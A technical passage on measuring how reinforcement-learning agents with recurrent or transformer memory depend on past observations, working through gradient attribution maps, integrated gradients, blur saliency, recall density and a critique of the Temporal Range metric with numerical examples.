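The current frame has shorter routes to the value estimate, including the skip connection around the memory, but past frames can affect it only through the memory. So if a past frame has a non-zero gradient, the estimate is sensitive to something the memory carried forward.

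The update factors depend on the memory model. In a single LRU layer, the factor is the same matrix W_A at every update. In a MinGRU layer, each entry of the state has its own factor, 1 − z, where z is the gate value. If z is 0.05 for twenty steps, 36 per cent of the gradient remains, while a single step with z close to 1 removes nearly all of it. A GRU's factors contain extra terms because its gates and proposed new content also depend on the previous state. A transformer has no chain of updates, so the gradient reaches each stored frame directly through the attention weights. In a single-layer transformer, the gradient is exactly zero for frames that have left the window.

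### An example with ten frames

A memory that holds one number is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose each observation is also a single number, and

h_t = 0.9 h_{t−1} + o_t, with h_0 = 0 and Q = h_n.

After ten frames, the value estimate is

Q = o_10 + 0.9 o_9 + 0.81 o_8 + … + 0.9⁹ o_1

so the gradient for frame t is 0.9^(10−t). The ten gradients add up to 6.51. The table shows each frame's share of that total, and its share if we square the gradients first.

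| Frame | Gradient | Share of total | Share after squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (latest) | 1.00 | 15% | 22% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 14% | 18% |
| 8 | 0.81 | 12% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 9% | 8% |
| 1 (earliest) | 0.39 | 6% | 3% |

The last three frames account for about 42 per cent of the total sensitivity and older frames account for the rest, even though the memory loses a tenth of its content at every step.

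The gradients in this example don't depend on what the frames contained. Suppose the first observation was 1 and the other nine were 0. Then Q is 0.39, and all of it came from the first frame, yet that frame has the smallest gradient. The gradient measures how much the estimate would change if a frame changed, not how much the frame contributed to it. In a real agent the layers around the memory are nonlinear, so the gradients do vary with the images, but they still don't measure contribution.

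Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give the general version, in which the state is a vector updated by h_t = A h_{t−1} + C x_t. If the output is R h_t for some matrix R, its gradient with respect to the input k steps back is R Aᵏ C. With more than one component, sensitivity doesn't have to fade steadily with age. Suppose one component keeps 0.9 of its content at each step, another keeps 0.5, and the value estimate is the first minus the second. The gradient k steps back is then 0.9ᵏ − 0.5ᵏ, which is 0 for the current frame, 0.40 one step back, and peaks at 0.60 three steps back. A hotspot three frames ago could therefore reflect how the memory works, even if nothing special happened in that frame.

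### Choosing what to differentiate

Wang and colleagues differentiate the Q values of all five actions and add up the sizes of the gradients. Their project page instead describes the same kind of map using the V value. These two choices can rank pixels very differently. For example, three pixels in an old frame of Navigator might affect the Q values in different ways at a moment when the best action is to step right and the second best is to step up. Brightening pixel A raises all five Q values at a rate of 2. Pixel B affects only the value of stepping right, at the same rate, and pixel C affects only the value of opening the current cell.

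| Quantity | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q values, sizes added over actions | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| V value (the best action's Q value) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Q values minus their average, sizes added | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Lead of the best action over the second best | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Summing the Q gradients gives pixel A by far the highest score, although pixel A cannot change which action has the highest Q value. Subtracting the average Q value removes shifts common to all actions and leaves an estimate of each action's relative advantage. Pixel C still gets a high score, even though opening an empty cell was never a serious option. To learn why the agent stepped right rather than up, a researcher should differentiate the Q value for right minus the Q value for up. The V value or the summed Q values are better suited to questions about the agent's expected return.

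For agents that learn a policy directly, the corresponding quantity is the probability of each action, π(a | ŝ_n). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0 unless we take their magnitudes before summing. The derivative of an action's probability with respect to its own *logit*, the raw score that the network converts into a probability, is π(1 − π). This is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. A map based on probabilities can therefore look faint when the agent is nearly certain, although its logits may still be sensitive to the past. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps. Wang and colleagues write their formula with probabilities, but their pixel map for a PPO agent shows gradients of the logits.

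The policy and the value estimate can also depend on different parts of the image. In the Atari agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied, the regions that most affected the policy were generally very different from those that most affected the value estimate. In Space Invaders, the policy became sensitive to an alien as the agent began to aim, and the value estimate became sensitive to that alien later, shortly before the shot that would earn the reward. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report that value estimates often depend on older observations than the policy does.

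Some later methods try to isolate what matters for the chosen action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that builds its maps from specificity and relevance. Such a method could help with pixels like A and C.

### Norms, signs and colours

Each pixel has three colour channels and each channel has five gradients, one per action, so a map has to reduce fifteen numbers to one. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, Wang and colleagues take the absolute value of each gradient and add over actions. Their conference paper squares the gradients in the main formula for the maps:

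Σ_a ‖∇_{o_t} Q(ŝ_n, a)‖²

It uses the L1 norm, which takes absolute values, to reduce a whole frame to one number. The captions for two of its maps also list different norms, L2 for BattleShip and L1 for Navigator.

Squaring gradients makes strong ones stand out more than taking absolute values does. If one pixel has a gradient of 1 and another has 0.1, the second is a tenth as bright with absolute values and a hundredth as bright with squares. The BattleShip maps could therefore look more concentrated than the Navigator maps even if the agents used their memories similarly.

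The choice matters even more when we total the gradients in a frame. Suppose one frame has a single pixel with a gradient of 10, and another has 100 pixels with a gradient of 1 each. Adding absolute values gives 10 for the first frame and 100 for the second, while adding squares gives 100 for both. An image contains 49,152 numbers, so if we use absolute values, tiny gradients across an empty background can add up to more than the gradient of a small treasure. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squares over all inputs and outputs, and list their method's dependence on the norm as a limitation.

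All of these norms discard the gradient's sign. In the first frame of Navigator, brightening part of the treasure might raise the value of stepping right and brightening part of a TNT block might lower it, but both would appear as bright spots. To see the direction of the effect, a researcher has to keep the signs and look at one action at a time. Adding signed gradients over actions would hide effects that cancel, such as a pixel that raises the value of stepping right and lowers the value of stepping left by the same amount.

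Finally, the colour scale can change how old a memory appears. If each frame has its own scale, its brightest pixel gets the full colour however small the gradient, so all ten frames in the earlier example would look equally important. On a shared scale, the first frame would be 39 per cent as bright as the last with absolute values, and 15 per cent as bright with squares. A shared scale is better for comparing frames. Separate scales make it easier to see where the sensitivity lies within a faint frame, provided that each frame's total appears next to it.

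### What the map leaves out

The memory also receives the previous action at each step, as five numbers, and a map over observations does not show their effect. In Navigator, an agent can locate the cursor by looking at the current frame or by starting from the first frame and tracking its moves. Wang and colleagues mention the second method when they explain how the past restores the full state. If a network has learned this method, its value estimates may depend heavily on past actions that the map does not show.

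The same backward passes can compute gradients for the action inputs. These gradients are harder to interpret, because the agent either stepped left or didn't, and a slight increase in "left" corresponds to nothing in the game. They also need a separate colour scale, since each step has only five action inputs but tens of thousands of pixel values.

A memory can even contain useful information that didn't come from any observation or action. For example, a network could add 1 to one entry of its recurrent state at every step. This entry counts the steps and could have a large effect on the value estimate, but changing a pixel would not change the entry, so its contribution to every attribution map is zero.

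*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) reports an example from XLand-MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds. Episodes lasted at most 32 steps, and the reward for success fell over time, so the value of a position depended on how many steps remained. An LSTM agent's recurrent state encoded the time step. Erasing that state at every step lowered the agent's performance by 28 percentage points, and giving the agent a clock restored 24 of those points, so most of the apparent advantage of memory came from knowing the time. An attribution map over observations could easily fail to show this useful role of memory.

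### When a gradient misses a stored fact

A network can store a fact in a way that small changes to the observation do not affect, which leaves the gradient close to zero. Suppose an observation o is either 1 or −1, for example because the treasure is on the right or on the left, and the memory stores

m = tanh(10 o)

The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Here m is almost exactly 1 or −1, so it records the side perfectly well. Changing o from 1 to −1 changes m by 2. The gradient at o = 1, however, is

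10 (1 − tanh²(10)) ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁸

If the value estimate were equal to m, the map would be blank at this observation even though the observation completely determined the estimate. The computed gradient may be exactly zero because 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh(10) to 1.

This is called *saturation*. It is a particular concern for memory because small disturbances in the input hardly affect a saturated entry, which makes it a good way to store a yes-or-no fact. At o = 0, where the observation gives no hint about the side, the gradient is 10. A gradient map could therefore highlight an ambiguous observation and miss a clear one. GRUs and MinGRUs use tanh for new content, so they can saturate. The LRU's update is linear, so it cannot saturate, though other layers in the network might still flatten the gradient.

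### Integrated gradients

One remedy is to add up gradients over a large change instead of measuring a single one. *Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from a reference input called the *baseline* and moves in a straight line to the actual input. For pixel i of a past frame o_t, with baseline frame o′_t and the rest of the game left alone, the attribution is

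IG_i = (o_{t,i} − o′_{t,i}) ∫₀¹ ∂Q/∂o_{t,i} dα

where the network receives the frame o′_t + α (o_t − o′_t) at each point along the line. In the saturation example, a baseline of −1 gives an attribution of 2, which is the full effect of changing sides. A baseline of 0 gives 1.

The attributions for all pixels add up to the difference between the value estimates for the actual frame and the baseline, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by averaging gradients at a limited number of points, so comparing the sum of the attributions with this difference provides a check on the calculation. In the example, ten evenly spaced points between −1 and 1 give an attribution of 1.72 instead of 2, because most of the change happens in a narrow region around 0. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used 100 steps for recordings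 of brain activity, and 100 points would be ample here.

The result depends on the baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that this can be an advantage, because an explicit baseline makes the researcher's question clear. For the first frame of Navigator, a baseline board without the treasure measures the effect of the treasure's presence, while one with the treasure on the opposite side measures the effect of its position. With a plain black frame, the result mixes the effects of the treasure, the TNT, the cursor and the background. Any pixel that is already black also gets an attribution of zero, however much the network relies on it, because the first factor in the formula is zero.

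The same paper tested the method on the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with three variables. With the average state as the baseline, all three variables appeared unimportant near the centre of the system's range, because the method multiplies by the difference from the baseline, which is small there. The paper also warns that an average state may never occur. The average of many Navigator boards, for instance, would show a faint treasure in every cell. Even when both endpoints are valid boards, the images between them show half-faded objects that the network never saw in training, so its gradients there may tell us little about how it plays.

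Integrated gradients over a sequence also require a choice about how to treat time. *TIMING* (2025) gives the formula for every time step and feature of a time series, and notes that the usual baseline is zero throughout. For a game, this means fading in all the frames together. The first frame can then get a different attribution than it would if it alone changed, because the network's response to it may depend on later frames. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) discusses how difficult it is to align a baseline in time with a heart recording. A baseline from another game of Navigator would raise a similar problem, because the cursor would be in different places at the same step and the attributions would partly reflect that mismatch.

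### Blurring a past frame

Perturbation saliency, the blurring method described earlier, does not use gradients. Greydanus and colleagues used it because gradient maps of Atari agents were hard to read. They argued that a gradient can point towards changes that have no visual meaning and produce images unlike anything in the game. A blur is a more natural change, and they interpreted it as making the agent less certain about what is at that location.

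To blur around position (i, j), they mix the original image I with a blurred copy A:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The mask M is strongest at (i, j) and fades smoothly with distance. This avoids the sharp edges of a grey square, which a network might respond to as if they were an object. They repeated the blur at every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 positions on an image of 80 by 80 pixels. The change in the output approximates the gradient in the direction of the blur, and they suggested that limiting the gradient to this direction makes the maps easier to read.

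They also tested the method on agents for which they knew the answer. They trained agents to copy an expert's actions. Some agents saw added pixels at the top of the screen that gave the expert's most likely move, while others saw random values there. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by their play, but the maps clearly differed in all three games.

Extending the method to memory means blurring an earlier frame t instead of the current one, replaying the rest of the recorded game and computing the same score from the change in V at step n. This could help explain why, as the ball approached in Pong, their agent's policy was sensitive to its own paddle but hardly at all to the ball. They attributed this to the ball's predictable movement. The agent's LSTM may have let it predict the ball's path from earlier frames, and blurring those frames would test that. This method takes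 much more computation than gradients. At the same spacing, ten frames of 128 by 128 pixels would need about 6,760 replays, compared with five backward passes.

The blur also has to remove the information that the agent uses. In the saturation example, a mild blur that moves o from 1 to 0.5 changes m by only 0.00009, because tanh(5) is still almost 1. A stronger blur that moves o to 0 changes m by 1. A treasure that remains recognisable after blurring may therefore appear unimportant. Blurring an empty cell on a plain background changes nothing, so this method cannot show that the agent relied on the absence of TNT there. To test that, a researcher would have to add a block of TNT to the old frame.

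## Summarise reliance on the past over many games

A striking attribution map may come from an unusual game. Suppose an agent's value estimate depends strongly on the first frame in only one game in ten. A researcher who draws maps for twenty games has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one such game, and could mistake that dependence for the agent's normal behaviour. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps of reinforcement-learning agents and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They recommend using the maps to explore an agent's behaviour rather than to explain it.

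Wang and colleagues average the gradients over many games into a curve called the recall density, partly to check that the maps they picked were representative. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reduce the gradients to a single number called Temporal Range.

An earlier paper, *Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016), also summarised an agent's memory in one number. It used observed play to estimate the mutual information between an agent's history and its current action, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This gives a lower bound on the memory that any agent would need to behave that way. The method requires no gradients or access to the network, but it measures an amount of information, while the two newer summaries describe how old the influential observations are.

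### Recall density step by step

The calculation starts from the same gradients as an attribution map. For each frame o_t of a recorded game, add up the absolute gradients over all pixels, colour channels and actions:

z_t = Σ_a ‖∇_{o_t} Q(ŝ_n, a)‖₁

Here n is the last step before the game ends. Next, divide by the total for the whole game, so that each frame has a share and the shares add up to 1:

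δ_t = z_t / (z_0 + z_1 + … + z_n)

Games differ in length, so the third step replaces the frame number t with τ = t/n, which runs from 0 at the first frame to 1 at the current one. The final step averages the shares at matching values of τ over many games.

Two short games with invented gradient norms illustrate this. Game A has six frames, at τ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so two fall in each third of the game. Game B has three frames, one in each third.

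| | Gradient norm of each frame, oldest first | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 6, 2, 1, 1, 4, 6 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Game B | 10, 30, 160 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Average | | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.65 |

Game A's norms add up to 20, and its first two frames contribute 8, or 40 per cent. Game B's norms add up to 200, and its first third contributes 10, or 5 per cent. On average, 22.5 per cent of the sensitivity falls on the first third of the game. If we had pooled the raw norms instead, the first third would have accounted for 18 out of 220, or 8 per cent, because game B's larger gradients would have outweighed game A's.

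Adding up each game's shares within each bin before averaging across games, as in the table, gives every game the same weight. In the 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues instead define the average at a given τ using the share of the single frame there, which in the example gives 0.175 at τ = 0, 0.10 at τ = 0.5 and 0.55 at τ = 1. A game with twice as many frames has about half as large a share in each frame, so it counts about half as much in this average.

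Bins can also mislead when games are short. A game with four frames has τ values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which puts one frame in the first third, one in the middle and two in the last. The last third would therefore get half of the total even if the agent were equally sensitive to all four frames. Wang and colleagues use thirds for their overview and sixteen bins for the individual memory models. Any game with fewer than sixteen frames leaves some of those sixteen bins empty. One safeguard is to give every frame in the same recorded games an equal share, bin the result, and plot it next to the measured density.

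### What the shares leave out

Dividing by the total discards the overall size of the gradients. If every norm in game A were a thousand times smaller, its row in the table would be the same, even though a slight change to any frame would hardly affect the value estimate. Two agents can therefore have identical recall densities even if one's value estimates are far more sensitive to past observations than the other's.

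Rescaling time discards the number of steps. In a game of 20 frames, the last 5 per cent is the current frame alone. In a game of 400 frames, it is the last 20 frames, and the agent has to remember something for 19 steps to use the oldest of them. A density that peaks near τ = 1 could therefore come from an agent that uses only the current frame or from one with a fairly long memory. The last third also always contains the current frame, so its share isn't a measure of recent memory.

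The density also covers only the value estimates at the end of each game, which is often an unusual moment. At the end of a successful game of Navigator, the cursor is on the treasure and the agent only has to open it. The blocks of TNT no longer matter, so the density could show little sensitivity to them even if the agent had relied on their positions while crossing the board. To check for this earlier reliance, a researcher can cut the recorded games at randomly chosen steps and compute the gradients there, or draw separate densities for early, middle and late decisions.

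An average may also not match any individual game. An average share of 0.5 for the first third could mean that it held half of the sensitivity in every game, or all of it in half the games and none in the rest. The second pattern would suggest that the agent uses its early observations only in certain situations, which would be worth investigating. Plotting the spread over games, or a few dozen individual curves, shows which pattern occurred.

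Agents are also hard to compare because each plays its own games. A careless Navigator agent that hits TNT after three moves and a careful one that lasts fifteen will have different densities even if their memories work the same way. Replaying one set of recorded games through both networks removes this difference, but shows at least one of them situations it would not normally reach.

### Temporal Range and its axioms

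Temporal Range answers a simpler question: how many steps back, on average, are the observations that affect the agent's output? Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues derive it from a few rules for the linear case, in which the final output is a weighted sum of the observations,

y_T = B_1 o_1 + B_2 o_2 + … + B_T o_T

and each B_t is a matrix. The first rule is that an output which depends only on the observation k steps back must score k. The second concerns a sum of two such maps that use different time steps. Its score must be the average of their separate scores, weighted by their magnitudes. Only one measure follows both rules:

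range = Σ_t ‖B_t‖ (T − t) / Σ_t ‖B_t‖

The proof relies on the fact that any linear map is a sum of pieces that each use one time step. The first rule fixes the score of each piece, and the second fixes how to combine them. For example, an output of 5 o_{T−1} + o_{T−3} scores (5 × 1 + 1 × 3)/6, or 1.33. For a nonlinear network, the gradients take the place of the matrices.

Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, developed these rules for graph neural networks, where distance is the number of links between two nodes rather than time steps. They first derived a version without the division, in which many short connections add up to a long range, so ten connections of length 1 score 10. Dividing by the total magnitude brings the score back to 1.

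Both papers state the second rule slightly too loosely. As written, it weights two maps by their multipliers and ignores the size of the maps themselves. The score of 5 o_{T−1} + o_{T−3} is then 2 if we treat 5 o_{T−1} as one of the maps, and 1.33 if we treat the 5 as a multiplier. The rule and the formula above are correct if both maps have a magnitude of 1 before multiplication.

### The published values

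An agent produces an output at every step, not just the last one, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues combine the gradients of many outputs. Let J_{s,t} be the matrix of derivatives of the output at step s with respect to the observation at step t. In a window of T steps, the weight of observation t is its average effect on all later outputs:

w_t = (‖J_{t+1,t}‖ + ‖J_{t+2,t}‖ + … + ‖J_{T,t}‖) / (T − t)

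Temporal Range is then Σ w_t (T − t) / Σ w_t. The outputs are the agent's action scores, and the published settings list a window of 32 steps.

The team trained agents with PPO for ten million steps on tasks from the original POPGym. They compared a GRU, an LSTM, Long Expressive Memory (LEM) and LinOSS. LEM is a recurrent network designed to track both fast and slow changes, and LinOSS is a linear model whose state oscillates. Three of the tasks are versions of CartPole. In the first, the agent observes everything. Stateless CartPole hides the positions, and the noisy version also adds noise to the observations. In Repeat First, the agent must repeat the first observation throughout the game. In Copy-k, it must repeat at each step the observation from exactly k steps earlier, so the correct answer is known.

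| Task | GRU range | GRU return | LEM range | LEM return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.9 | 1.00 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| Stateless CartPole | 4.4 | 1.00 | 12.5 | 0.89 |
| Noisy Stateless CartPole | 9.8 | 0.49 | 12.3 | 0.53 |
| Repeat First | 3.7 | 0.36 | 17.8 | 0.54 |
| Copy-1 | 8.4 | 0.98 | 10.6 | 0.98 |
| Copy-3 | 7.9 | 0.95 | 12.1 | 0.82 |
| Copy-5 | 10.5 | 0.65 | 15.1 | 0.46 |
| Copy-10 | 12.2 | 0.47 | 16.6 | 0.52 |

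The GRU's range increases as CartPole becomes less observable, which is what a measure of memory use should show. But a longer range doesn't mean better play. On Repeat First, the LSTM had a range of 12.5 and a perfect score of 1.00, while the LEM had a range of 17.8 and scored 0.54.

The Copy tasks are the best test of the scale, and the measured ranges do not match the lags. On Copy-1, the GRU copied the previous observation almost perfectly, yet its range was 8.4 instead of 1. The paper's calibration table gives an average error of 7.4 steps for this task. The error falls to 2.3 steps on Copy-10, but that agent's return was only 0.47, so it had not learned to copy from ten steps back, and its range of 12.2 can't be a successful measurement of that lag. The required lag grew tenfold between the two tasks while the GRU's range grew by less than half, so the error shrank mainly because the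 required lag moved closer to the measured ranges.

### Why a perfect copier gets the wrong score

The definition itself causes most of the error on Copy-1. It measures the age of every observation from the end of the window, even when the output that used the observation came much earlier. If the agent used observation 1 at step 2, the influence lasted one step, but in a 32-step window the formula gives a lag of 31.

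A window of four steps is small enough to work through. Take an agent that always copies the previous observation, with every gradient equal to 1. Observation 1 affects only one of the three later outputs, so its weight is 1/3. Observation 2 affects one of two, for a weight of 1/2, and observation 3 has a weight of 1. Their lags from the end are 3, 2 and 1, so

range = (3 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1) / (1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 3 / 1.83 = 1.64

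For a perfect k-step copier in a window of T steps, observation t affects only the output at step t + k, if that falls inside the window. Its weight is therefore 1/(T − t) for t up to T − k, and 0 afterwards. Write j for the lag T − t, which runs from k to T − 1. Each term of the numerator is j × 1/j = 1, and there are T − k of them, so

range = (T − k) / (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/(T−1))

This is the harmonic mean of the whole numbers from k to T − 1. With T = 32 and k = 1, it equals 31/4.03, or about 7.7, which is close to the 8.4 measured for the GRU.

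The paper's appendix derives a different score for a perfect copier, exactly k, by setting every output before the last one to zero. Only one observation then has any weight, and the score is its lag. The algebra is correct for that case, but an agent playing Copy-k has to answer at every step, and the experiments averaged over all of those answers.

A second set of published results supports this explanation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also used the largest gradient for each observation instead of the average. A perfect copier's nonzero weights are then all equal, so its score is the mean of the numbers from k to T − 1, which is (T − 1 + k)/2.

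| Task | Perfect copier, average | GRU, average | Perfect copier, largest | GRU, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-1 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Copy-3 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 17.0 | 15.9 |
| Copy-5 | 13.9 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Copy-10 | 18.4 | 12.2 | 20.5 | 17.4 |

With the largest gradient, the GRU scored about 16 on most tasks, including all three versions of CartPole. The paper attributes this clustering to the largest gradients being similar in size across tasks. A simpler explanation is that the formula gives (31 + 1)/2 = 16 for any agent that is most sensitive to the previous observation, and about equally so throughout the window, whatever the size of its gradients. On Copy-3, where the GRU played well, both of its scores are below those of a perfect copier, which suggests that its outputs were also sensitive to more recent observations that it didn't need.

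On CartPole, a policy that depended only on the observation two steps back would score 9.9. The LEM agent also scored 9.9, and the LSTM scored slightly lower, at 9.6. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues take these values as a sign that the two agents relied on a longer history than the task needed. The agents may have done so, but the values are just as consistent with sensitivity to the last two or three observations.

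The GRU's 1.9 is puzzling for the opposite reason. If an agent's sensitivity depends only on an observation's age, not its position in the window, its range is a weighted average of the scores of perfect copiers and can't be below 7.7 in a full window of 32 steps. The GRU scored less than that on CartPole, Stateless CartPole and Repeat First. Its gradients may have been much stronger near the end of the window, or some windows may have been shorter, but in either case 1.9 doesn't simply mean that the GRU remembers about two steps.

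### Measuring the lag from each output

Temporal Range can be repaired by measuring each lag from the output concerned. For the output at step s, compute

r_s = Σ_{t≤s} ‖J_{s,t}‖ (s − t) / Σ_{t≤s} ‖J_{s,t}‖

and then average r_s over the outputs. This follows Bamberger and colleagues, who calculate a separate range for each node before averaging over the graph. A perfect k-step copier now scores exactly k, provided that we skip the first k outputs, which have nothing to copy. It is best to use only outputs late in the window, because an output at the third step can't depend on anything more than two steps old and would pull the average down.

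The repaired formula also includes the current observation, at a lag of zero. The published one leaves it out, since its weights count only outputs that come after an observation. Suppose an agent's output is

y_s = o_s + 0.001 o_{s−10}

The agent relies almost entirely on its current observation. The published formula omits the first term, so it gives this agent 18.4, the same as a perfect ten-step copier. The repaired formula gives 0.01. For an agent that ignores the past completely, the published formula is undefined because both sums are zero. The paper assigns that agent a range of 0, but the slightest dependence on the previous observation, spread evenly over the window, would raise the range to 7.7.

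The two invented games show a milder version of the same effect. The results below use only the value estimate at the end of each game and count lags from there.

| | Average lag with the current frame | Average lag without it | Current frame's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 2.35 | 3.36 | 30% |
| Game B | 0.25 | 1.25 | 80% |

Neither average describes game A well. The agent's value estimate in that game depends mostly on the first frame, five steps back, and on the last two frames. The frames two and three steps back, where the average falls, have the smallest gradients in the game.

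An average lag is a poor guide to how many observations an agent needs. If 90 per cent of its sensitivity falls one step back and 10 per cent falls thirty steps back, the average is 3.9, but a window of five frames would cut off the older observation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues propose using the range as an upper bound on the window an agent needs, then confirming it by shortening the agent's history and measuring its return. The confirmation is essential because the range is an average and can't provide such a bound by itself.

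### Choosing a summary and reporting it

The right time scale usually depends on the rules of the game. In partially observable Navigator, the important frame is always the first one, however long the game lasts, so recall density places it at τ = 0 in every game. In Skittles, a block enters the screen about a dozen steps before it reaches the agent, both early and late in the game. Rescaling time would spread those frames over different values of τ, so it is better to plot the shares against the number of steps back. A single average lag is convenient for ranking many agents or tracking one agent during training, once you have checked the curves behind it for multiple peaks.

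Readers need the current frame's share and the total gradient of the past frames alongside any summary. Without these, a weak dependence on old observations looks the same as a strong one. The total gradient depends on the scale of the rewards and pixel values, so it is comparable only between agents with the same inputs and outputs. Readers also need the number of games, their lengths, the spread between games and between training seeds, the step at which the gradients were taken, and the norm used to measure their size.

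The agent's return belongs in the summary too. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest trying a simpler network or a shorter history when the range is long and the return is high on a task that hardly needs memory. If the range is short and the return is poor on a partially observable task, the agent may need more memory or longer training. If noise lengthens the range without improving the return, they recommend re-examining how the agent processes its observations. These are sensible starting points, but they depend on measuring the range on a correct scale.

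When an agent's network doesn't allow gradients, the same team trains a small LEM agent on the task and measures that instead. The result describes the LEM agent, which may have solved the task differently from the original agent. On CartPole, the GRU and LEM agents had almost the same return, but the published range was 1.9 for the GRU and 9.9 for the LEM, so an LEM would have been a poor substitute for the GRU.

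Finally, it helps to compute the same summary for an untrained copy of the network, because a long range may not be learned. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, left the recurrent units of GRU and LRU agents at their random starting values and trained only the layers around them. These agents could still recall information over hundreds of steps, and they were competitive with fully trained ones on a wide range of partially observable tasks. For example, if a linear memory has a single component that happens to start out keeping 0.99 of its content at each step, its average lag over a window of 32 frames is 14.6 before any training. If the trained network also scores 14.6, the score is little evidence of what the agent learned to remember.

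## Interpret attributions to the past when the present frame is enough

An attribution map usually has no right answer to compare it with. The fully observable version of a game supplies one. If the current frame o_t shows the whole state, the optimal value of an action depends on that frame alone:

Q*(o_0, a_0, …, o_t, a) = Q*(o_t, a), so ∂Q*/∂o_k = 0 for every earlier frame k < t.

A network that computed exactly this function would produce a map that is blank except in the last frame. Wang and colleagues found that trained agents' maps are not blank in earlier frames. They call this pattern *value smearing* and treat it as a fault in the agents. The maps do show that the value estimates are sensitive to earlier frames, but they don't settle whether this sensitivity is a mistake, because it can arise for several reasons.

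The comparison works only if the frame shows everything that matters. Wang and colleagues design each fully observable game to meet this condition, but anyone building new twins should check for step limits. In CartPole the total return is at most 1, so a balanced pole with a hundred steps left is worth more than one with five steps left. If the frame didn't show the time remaining, the agent would have to track it to estimate the value correctly. A recurrent network can do this by adding up some feature that appears in every frame, and the background pixels of old frames would then correctly get attribution.

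### The evidence for value smearing

Wang and colleagues' project page shows attribution maps for an LRU agent and a GRU agent on tasks where only the present frame should matter. For both agents, the highlighted regions extend back over earlier frames. The agents had finished training, so this was not a passing stage of learning, and they had a skip connection around the memory, so the architecture did not force them to use the past.

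Recall density, each frame's average share of the total gradient, extends the result beyond single maps. If each game is cut into thirds, an agent that ignored old frames would have all its density in the last third. Wang and colleagues instead found density spread over all three thirds in every game, even CartPole. The test is lenient because the last third also contains old frames. The sample was also small, with five games for each memory model in the 2025 preprint.

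Finer curves, with sixteen bins and five training seeds, show the same thing for each of the GRU, LRU, MinGRU, transformer and linear transformer. The preprint's best case was the MinGRU on CartPole, where about half of the density still fell on old observations.

The team then checked whether the pattern was peculiar to PQN, their main training method.

- With PPO, an LRU agent's action scores on fully observable CartPole were sensitive to past frames. Wang and colleagues call this *policy smearing*, and they also report it in the recall density for the easy games.
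- With DQN, smearing appeared in the recall density for three easy games and in BattleShip maps for the LRU and the linear transformer.
- With PQN and a discount factor of 0, the network learns to predict only the immediate reward. The map for an LRU on CartPole still showed smearing.

Other networks behave similarly. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured a Temporal Range of 12.4 steps on fully observable CartPole for LinOSS, the oscillating linear model. This was the highest of their four architectures, though the published scale exaggerates short lags. The researchers take a milder view of such results, writing that long tails on nearly Markov tasks can be "unnecessary yet harmless".

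### BattleShip and Navigator side by side

For BattleShip and Navigator, Wang and colleagues show the two twins' maps one above the other, both for LRU agents. The rows differ in how much an old frame could contribute.

In partially observable BattleShip, the frame in which the agent fired at a cell may be the only one that shows the result, so a good agent has to be sensitive to it. In the fully observable version, the latest frame also shows that result. In Navigator, the agent needs the first frame when the game is partially observable, but that frame adds nothing to the latest one when the game is fully observable.

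The maps show much less contrast than this. Attribution reaches earlier frames in both versions, and Wang and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks tend to solve both the same way, storing and recalling observations whether or not the task requires it. Each network trained on only one version, so the one given the whole board didn't learn this from a game that required memory. The cause must lie in the network, the training method or something the two versions share, such as the similarity between consecutive frames.

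The maps don't support the project page's stronger claim that such agents are "memorizing noise rather than extracting state". Old frames of fully observable Navigator contain the same treasure and TNT as the current one, so they provide accurate but redundant information about the state. And an LRU agent that scores 0.99 on CartPole has clearly extracted the state well enough to balance the pole.

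### The value of the agent's own play

Q* is the value of optimal play. A value estimate may instead track the return the agent itself will get, which can depend on history even when Q* does not.

Critics are networks that estimate values during training to help a policy improve. Some researchers give the critic the true state of the game while the policy sees only observations. Baisero and Amato (2021) proved in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that the state alone does not generally determine the policy's value. In their example, an agent has to visit a certain spot to read a clue. The state doesn't record whether the agent has read it, so the same state can have a high value after one history and a low value after another.

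The critic also needs the policy's memory. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* that for a recurrent policy, the state and the memory together determine the value. The state and memory determine the probabilities of the next action, the state and action determine those of the next state, and the next state determines those of the next observation, which updates the memory. Repeating these steps covers the whole future, so two histories that lead to the same state and memory have the same value.

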